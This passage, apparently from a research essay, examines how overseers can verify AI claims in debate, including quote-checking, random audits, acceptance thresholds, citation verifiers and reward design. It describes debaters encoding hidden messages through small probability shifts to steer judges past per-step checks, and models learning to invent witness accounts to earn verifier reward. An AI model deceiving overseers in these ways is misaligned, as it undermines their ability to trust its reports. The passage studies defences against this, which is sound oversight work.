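If a debater correctly paraphrases the log by saying that the bridge was shut for forty minutes, the program will not verify the claim because those words are not in the log. The debater can easily fix this by quoting both sentences and letting the judge subtract the times. Requiring exact quotes causes more trouble when the support is spread through the text, as it is for a character's motives. Khan and colleagues examined the debates in which human judges chose wrongly, and in 26% of them the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes. Michael and colleagues raise a related concern about knowledge that comes from many examples. After thirty years, a keeper might be able to tell from the sound of the water that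 the deck is about to flood, but no short quote could prove it.

An accurate quote can mislead when taken out of context. Suppose another entry reads: "A caller said that flooding had closed the bridge. The keeper found the deck dry and the gate open." The program marks the words "flooding had closed the bridge" as verified because they match the log exactly. It ignores punctuation, so it would even verify a question quoted as a statement. An opponent who has read the log can quote the next sentence, which a single adviser arguing that the bridge was closed would leave out. This remedy depends on the opponent's skill. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had chosen its quotes poorly in 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

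One debater reports that the keeper blamed flooding, and the other reports that the keeper spoke of locking the gate to paint it. Because the keeper's statement was spoken, neither debater can quote a text, so the judge should disregard both reports and keep its earlier belief. If the judge relies on the reports anyway, the debater with the better story is likely to win, whether or not anyone phoned the keeper.

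With a transcript of the call, the rule would apply to the statement, but an exact match would prove only that the words are in the transcript. The match is evidence of what was said on the call only if the transcript comes from a recording that neither debater controls.

The rule can extend to other kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest running programs in debates about code, and even real experiments in debates about unsettled science. In each case the judge or a trusted tool has to obtain the result, because a debater's report of an experiment would need checking as much as its report of a phone call.

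### What cross-examination adds when there is no text

Without a text, an opponent can still ask questions. The pixel experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, since a liar did much worse after committing to one false label. If a debater has to state early when the keeper locked the gate, how deep the water was and how long the call lasted, it can't change those details later to fit the evidence. As in court, the most useful questions have answers that somebody can check against an independent record.

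But the judge's questions may add little. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters between rounds. Their debaters also had a story to quote from, so a question could prompt them to quote new evidence. If an AI system's report is the only record of a phone call, debaters can answer a question only by quoting more of that report.

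An opponent's silence is also less informative here than in the story debates, where both sides had read the text. An opponent who did not hear the call cannot tell a true report from a false one unless it has the recording or can contact the keeper itself.

An opponent can argue that the evidence does not settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. The other side could respond by naming a record that would settle the matter. If no such record exists, the judge should leave the claim unresolved. The debater must defend its admission because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

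A judge that cannot inspect the evidence must be able to express doubt. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment gave probabilities, and those who were at least 95% sure after a human debate were right 88% of the time. They were overconfident even with a trusted text, so an overseer should be wary of high confidence when there is no text.

### True evidence chosen to steer the judge

Even if a debate leads to the right verdict and everything the debaters say is accurate, a debater may still be able to influence what else the judge believes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected. The judge never asked about maintenance, and the opponent has no reason to object if the bridge really is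 unsafe.

Holland and colleagues prove that this freedom exists in a formal model of debate. One debater works through a long calculation and reports a probability at each step. The opponent estimates each probability too and can challenge a report that differs too much from its own. The judge then checks the disputed step. The rules have to tolerate small differences because honest estimates contain random error.

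A debater can exploit this tolerance by shifting every report slightly up or down, according to a hidden message:

reported probability = honest estimate + shift × (1 or −1, depending on the message)

Shifting a report by less than one-eighth of the difference that triggers a challenge barely affects the debater's chance of winning. But the information the reports give about the message grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds, until the message is fully conveyed. Checking each report on its own would therefore miss a bias that is clear from the whole series.

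The proposed remedy lets the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds:

average error = sum of (reported probability − checked probability) ÷ number of rounds

Random errors tend to cancel out in this average, but a constant shift does not. Catching a shift half as large takes four times as many rounds. Under the paper's bounds, catching a shift of one-eighth of the challenge threshold takes 256 rounds. A debater that used such a shift would then win at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim would still win at least 3 times in 5. However, this adds to the judge's work because it must check every step in the series.

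Holland and colleagues proved this result mathematically and did not test it on language models. It measures how much the judge could learn about the hidden message, whether or not the message is true or the judge notices it. So it proves that debaters have room to steer a judge, but not that judges would be misled. The remedy is also hard to apply to ordinary arguments, which don't come with a probability at each step, and it would not detect a single important omission.

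In the footbridge example, a debater might prove the closure with five true statements, three of which mention blocked drains. A judge can limit the harm by ruling only on the closure and recording that nobody has tested what the statements suggest about the drains. An overseer who scores debates only by whether the verdict was right would never notice the problem.

### Checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim

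*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a human reviewer can rely on an AI system's claim without seeing how the system reached it. The claim must stay the same throughout the review. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing the claim if it is false, however cleverly the system answers. The reviewer's error rate must have an upper limit, and the reviewer must decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Questions that only ask for clarification can suggest what to check next, but the answers don't count as evidence.

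In the paper's example, a system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, no matter how well the system explains the schedule.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail, because the system may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. The table assumes that a true claim passes each check 97% of the time, that the checks are independent, and that a claim is rejected if it fails any check.

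| Number of checks | True claim accepted | False claim accepted, if each check misses it 50% of the time | False claim accepted, if each check misses it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 86% | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 59 | 17% | Almost never | 5% |

Five strong checks work well. With weak checks, the reviewer needs 59 to reduce false acceptances to 5%, but running that many also rejects 83% of true claims. The organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once, although that would still reject 46% of conflict-free schedules at this error rate. The quality of the checks therefore matters as much for avoiding false rejections as for catching lies.

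The protocol also rejects a claim if the reviewer runs out of time before reaching the required amount of evidence. This is a safe default for someone deciding whether to act on an answer, but "not enough information" would be a more accurate verdict on the claim, since the system may only have needed another round.

The guarantees are proven, but their usefulness depends on whether anyone can supply the error rates. The paper's simulations used language models in place of human reviewers, so they don't show how often people make mistakes. Answers the reviewing model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

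Questioning an AI system about its call to the keeper does not meet these conditions, because nobody knows how likely the questions are to expose an invented call. Phoning the keeper would be a much better check. An overseer with too many reported witnesses to phone could call one in ten, chosen at random. If a call exposes an invented account 90% of the time, each invented account has a 9% chance of exposure, whatever the system writes.

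This check would miss 91% of invented accounts, but if a system invented 50, the overseer would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The calls would also help the overseer estimate how often the system invents witnesses, and so how much weight to give the accounts it did not check. This works only if the system cannot predict which witnesses the overseer will phone.

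## How to set an acceptance rule and test it for unfair rejection

Random phone calls can give an overseer a rough probability that a reported claim is true. The overseer then has to decide how high that probability must be to accept the claim, which depends on whether accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one would be worse.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, given all the evidence. Accepting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, and rejecting it is a mistake only if it is true:

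expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of a false acceptance

expected cost of rejecting = p × cost of a false rejection

Accepting costs no more than rejecting when

p ≥ cost of a false acceptance ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold for accepting a claim is a probability of 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. One walker's report gives the footbridge claim a probability of 0.67, which is too low, but reports from two independent walkers raise it to 0.94, so the claim passes.

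Legal theorists use the same formula to interpret standards of proof. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so the threshold for conviction is 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, the threshold is 0.5. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) uses the punishment to determine how bad each error is. If every three years in prison add one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Günther's threshold is always above one half, because an undeserved punishment is worse than no punishment.

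A verifier's threshold can reasonably be lower than that. If a walker reports that a bridge is about to collapse, ignoring a true report could be far worse than closing a sound bridge for an hour. A training reward needs a higher threshold, because rewarding a false claim teaches the model to make more false claims. Developers therefore have to weigh the harm of accepting false claims against the harm of rejecting true ones separately for each use.

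The number of true claims a verifier rejects depends on the claims' probabilities as well as its threshold, so a threshold of 0.8 does not mean that it will make four false rejections for every false acceptance. Suppose 100 claims each have a 0.94 probability of being true and another 100 each have a 0.67 probability. The verifier accepts the first group and rejects the second, so the expected result is 6 false acceptances and 67 false rejections, or about 11 false rejections for every false acceptance.

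A high probability may also not be enough. In a well-known puzzle, a bus hits a colour-blind pedestrian in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Most people think this figure alone should not make the company liable. A verifier has the same problem if 85% of an AI system's past claims about bridges were true. Every new claim about a bridge would start with a probability of 0.85 and pass without any evidence, and a reward based on this rule would be the same for true and false claims. The verifier should therefore also require evidence about the particular claim. Some legal scholars add that the evidence should be reasonably complete. If the council keeps a public log of closures and nobody has checked it, it is too early to accept the claim based on what two walkers said.

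### A label for claims that remain open

With one walker, the closure is more likely true than false, so the verifier should label it "unverified" rather than "false". This is the equivalent of a fact-checker's "not enough information". The human annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) used a similar scheme. They marked a claim "not supported" only if the evidence contradicted part of it, and otherwise could choose "cannot tell from evidence".

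Most benchmarks give no credit for leaving a question open. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. Under such grading, "I don't know" is never the best answer, because even a wild guess might score. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and scoring answers as follows:

correct answer = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong answer = −t ÷ (1 − t)

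For a target of 0.8, a wrong answer scores −4, which matches the weighting above. The expected score for asserting the closure is p − 4 × (1 − p), or about +0.71 with two walkers and −0.67 with one. A model with one walker's report does better if it repeats what the walker said and leaves the closure unverified.

An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved the same whatever the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to GRPO, the method used to train the three citation agents, and in particular to the way it divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct and two are wrong, the wrong ones get an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantage only in groups that contain correct answers,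 wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to keep training stable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions of which it could answer only about 5%, and its accuracy there fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average. A model that knows little about a small footbridge may be just as poor at recognising what it doesn't know.

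Judges may also fail to use a label for unresolved conflicts in the evidence. In an exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let judges report that the record of replacements conflicted with the other evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors that the incomplete record concealed, but the other three judges rarely or never did.

### One set of citations, five error rates

Applying a threshold requires knowing how reliable the judge's verdicts are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on scientific answers from four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. The models ran in two published research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and in a plain setup for comparison. Five verifiers checked the same citations. The most lenient found about 3% unsupported, and the strictest up to about 18%.

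The researchers also ran the verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The likelihood ratios in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. They are rough because only 71 of the pairs were unsupported.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Likelihood ratio of "supported" | Likelihood ratio of "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
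| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% | 5.9 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 5.5 | 0.59 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 7 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 9 | 0.77 |

DeBERTa, the strictest checker, wrongly rejected three-quarters of the supported claims. Because it rejects almost everything, its rejection of a claim is very weak evidence that the claim is unsupported. Goo and colleagues conclude that false rejections explain much of the rise from 3% to 18%. That is plausible, but if DeBERTa had made them at the same rate on the agents' answers, it would have flagged most of the citations there. It did not, so error rates measured on one kind of text don't carry over to another.

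The verifiers also flagged different citations. On 300 cited sentences, the published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged only about five of the same sentences. Two papers' rates of unsupported citations are therefore hard to compare unless both papers used the same verifier in the same way.

### How conformal calibration sets the cut-off

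Some of these verifiers score how likely the passage is to support the claim, from 0 to 1. Conformal calibration is a way to choose a cut-off on that score so that the verifier catches a chosen share of unsupported citations, even if the scores are poor. For a target of 90%, it works as follows.

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the verifier score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
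3. Compute k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, and use the k-th score as the cut-off. With 99 citations, k is 90.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th score, so the verifier has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. Adding 1 to n matters most for small samples. With 25 labelled citations, a cut-off without this correction caught 85%, while the corrected one caught 92%. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a cut-off that catches less than 90%.

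It also does not limit false rejections. A verifier that scored citations at random could meet the 90% target by flagging about 90% of them, good and bad. *CS-WCP* (2026), which adapts conformal methods to judges that face a changing mix of cases, warns that such a guarantee does not show that a judge is accurate or unbiased.

Goo and colleagues calibrated AttrScore on 1,375 unsupported pairs from a collection of questions about research papers. The cut-off caught 90% of similar held-out pairs, as intended. It flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. When the verifier rejects a citation, their system looks for another passage that supports the claim. If it finds none, it marks the citation for a person to review and leaves the sentence in place, which does less harm to a true claim than deleting the sentence.

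However, the unsupported pairs were easy to detect because each matched a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. When the researchers tried the cut-off on the 71 unsupported pairs from the other collection, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim, it caught only 37%. A new cut-off based on these harder pairs caught 90% of them, but it also flagged about 46% of the agents' citations. Even if 18% of all the agents' citations were unsupported, more than half of the flagged ones would be supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found similar failures with two small models as scorers when the calibration data came from a different source.

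### Why the guarantee may not cover testimony

A verifier can check a document by scoring how well the passage supports the claim, but the same score can't show whether a witness account is real. If an AI system writes "the keeper told me that flooding closed the bridge", the account supports the claim whether or not the system ever called the keeper. An invented account could score as high as a genuine one, or higher if the system has learned what the verifier rewards, so no cut-off on the score can separate them. To catch 90% of invented accounts, the verifier would have to flag nearly every witness account, including the genuine ones.

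A better score might include how well the account matches a private log, but someone would still have to calibrate it against labeled cases. Labeling a reported witness is harder than labeling a citation, because it requires finding out whether the conversation happened rather than just reading the passage. If one reported witness in ten is invented, an overseer would have to phone about 250 to find 25 invented ones, and some would not answer.

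The proof assumes that new unsupported claims resemble the ones in the sample, but a model trained against the verifier will change what it writes. Goo and colleagues leave this case to future work. For testimony, the overseer would have to keep making random calls and recalculating the cut-off.

### The matched-source audit

An auditor can test whether a verifier treats testimony unfairly by changing only the form of the source while keeping the truth of the claims and the strength of the evidence fixed. Nobody has yet run such an audit across documents, testimony and recordings, but earlier experiments suggest how to design one.

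The auditor first needs events with a known outcome, such as gate closures recorded in a log that the verifier can't see. Each event then gets several versions of the same evidence, perhaps a written notice, a transcript of a recorded statement and the recording itself. The versions should match in wording, level of detail and strength. If notices report a closure in 80% of the cases where one happened and 10% of the cases where none did, statements must do the same, so that both have a likelihood ratio of 8. All versions should come from one trusted archive. Otherwise a notice might be harder to forge than a statement, and the verifier would be right to prefer the notice.

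The main result is the difference between two false rejection rates:

unfair rejection gap = P(rejected, if true and spoken) − P(rejected, if true and written)

The auditor should calculate both rates using only claims whose evidence meets the acceptance threshold, since rejecting an inadequately supported claim is not a false rejection. To reliably detect a difference between rates of 20% and 30%, the auditor would need roughly 290 true claims in each form, or fewer if each event appears in both forms.

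The test also needs false claims. Suppose the verifier rejects more true claims when they are spoken. If it also accepts fewer false claims when they are spoken, it is applying a stricter threshold to speech. If it accepts just as many, it is worse at judging speech, and a lower threshold would not fix that. Shah and colleagues used matched items for a similar reason. They asked about the same old document at a date before its replacement, when citing it was correct. In a pilot, these items showed that a model that would otherwise have looked excellent at catching outdated citations was objecting to almost every old document, whatever the date.

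*Label Over Logic?* (2026) varied only the label saying who wrote a comment. People rated comments with faulty reasoning as more logical when the label named a human author or a human working with AI. Their ratings of sound comments did not change significantly, so an audit that used only sound comments would have missed the effect. The language models' ratings stayed stable for both kinds of comment, unlike the ratings of political arguments in Loi's experiments. A finding of no label effect on one kind of material may therefore not hold for another.

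The auditor should test the judge alone and then the whole verifier. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims when it could not see the source document and 15% when it could. A verifier that never passes recordings to its judge could reject nearly all true claims that rest on them, even if the judge is fair. In that case the developer needs to fix the input, because a new prompt for the judge would not help.

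### Measures of epistemic unfairness

An audit can also show who bears the false rejections. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a paper from April 2026, define a speaker's testimonial deficit as

deficit = |reliability − credibility assigned|

If the bridge keeper is right 95% of the time and a verifier treats the keeper as right 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.35. The formula takes the absolute value, so a speaker whose reliability the verifier overestimates by 0.35 gets the same number. An auditor should keep the sign to tell underestimates from overestimates.

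The paper then borrows measures of inequality from economics. The Gini index is 0 if everyone gets equal credibility and approaches 1 as a few people get nearly all of it. Suppose four equally reliable witnesses saw the flood, and a verifier gives full credit to the two whose words are online and none to the others. The Gini index is then 0.5. If the verifier instead gave all four a credibility of 0.1, the index would be 0, even though the verifier would now disbelieve four good witnesses. Equal credibility is also the wrong goal if some witnesses are more reliable than others.

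The dissimilarity index compares two groups:

D = ½ × sum over verdicts of |share of group A with that verdict − share of group B with that verdict|

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of true claims from officials and 30% of true claims from tenants, and leaves the rest unverified. The dissimilarity between the groups is D = ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so half of either group's true claims would need a different verdict to make the groups match. Quaresmini and colleagues use a simulated social network to show why it is useful to measure both overall inequality and dissimilarity between groups. Boosting the influence of randomly chosen users made attention more unequal overall than boosting one group did, but dissimilarity between the groups rose substantially only when one group was boosted.

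These measures require an estimate of each speaker's reliability, which real platforms rarely have. A matched-source audit can supply one, because the auditor knows which claims are true. Even then, you cannot tell from the measures whether a gap comes from prejudice or from unequal access to publication. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers don't capture the wrong done to someone others refuse to believe, and that a poor stand-in for credibility could hide the harm.

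### Three designs compared

A developer who wants fewer false rejections can keep a documents-only rule and improve its judge, combine all evidence into one score, or score different properties separately.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a system of the second kind. It sends several AI models questions about each part of a claim and combines their answers into a single probability. It limits how far any one answer can move the result, counts evidence with a shared origin only once, and accepts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. The test used only documents, with web search and the weighing of multiple sources turned off, so it doesn't show how the system would handle a witness.

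The system also starts every claim at even odds. A single walker with a likelihood ratio of 8 would then raise the closure to 0.89 instead of 0.67, putting it above the 0.8 threshold. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether it comes from the evidence or the starting odds.

Separate scores would show the difference. They would measure how strongly the evidence, if genuine, supports the claim, whether a third party could confirm that the evidence is genuine, and how reliable the source is. The encyclopedia's entry on legal probabilism describes a similar separation, in which the accuracy of an alcohol test is a separate variable from the driver's alcohol level. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* already separates some properties of documents, including whether the link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. For example, a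 calculus page might load correctly and be relevant to the claim that Taylor series are finite, yet contradict it. A program checked the links, while models proposed the labels for relevance and support. The models' labels differed on 263 decisions about relevance and 115 about support.

| Evidence for the closure | Documents only | One score | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council notice at a working link | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
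| Recorded call with the keeper, held by an archive | Ignores it | Accepts if it rates the keeper highly enough | Accepts after checking the recording |
| Real call that only the AI system reports | Ignores it | Depends on the assumed rate of invention | Strong support, low checkability: unverified |
| Invented call | Ignores it | Same result as for the real call | Same result as for the real call |

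Separate scores require more judgements, and each judgement can be wrong. They help only if the developer keeps them separate. If the reward is their average, a high score for support can offset a low score for relying on a witness whom nobody can check, and the AI system again gets credit for an invented call.

The best argument for accepting only documents is that a model can invent a witness in one sentence, while checking that witness takes a phone call. Training samples many answers, so if an exception for testimony earns reward even occasionally, the model is likely to find it and use it more often. A true claim that is rejected today can still pass later if somebody records the keeper's testimony, but a habit of inventing witnesses may be much harder to remove.

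Documents can be fabricated too. Hobbs and Hinson cite a database of 2,292 court cases that involve fabricated or suspect material from AI. But courts can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. This ability to check protects them, and a recording in a trusted archive can also be checked. The argument therefore justifies refusing credit for evidence that nobody can check, which is a narrower rule than refusing everything except documents.

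For calls without a recording, random checks could make the average reward for inventing a witness negative. Suppose a model receives 0.2 for reporting a witness, even though the claim stays unverified, but −4 if the overseer's check contradicts the report. At the detection rate assumed earlier, phoning one witness in ten exposes 9% of inventions, so the average reward for an invented witness is 0.91 × 0.2 − 0.09 × 4 = −0.18. If 5% of the calls made to check honest reports wrongly contradict them, the average reward for an honest report is still 0.995 × 0.2 − 0.005 × 4 = +0.18.

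The penalty must be large enough to discourage inventing witnesses. With a penalty of 1, inventing one would still yield an average reward of +0.09, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, can give a penalty of 4 no more effect than a penalty of 1. The scheme also needs witnesses somebody can phone, and many training questions have none. For those questions, reporting a witness should add nothing to the reward, and the verdict on the claim should still be "unverified".
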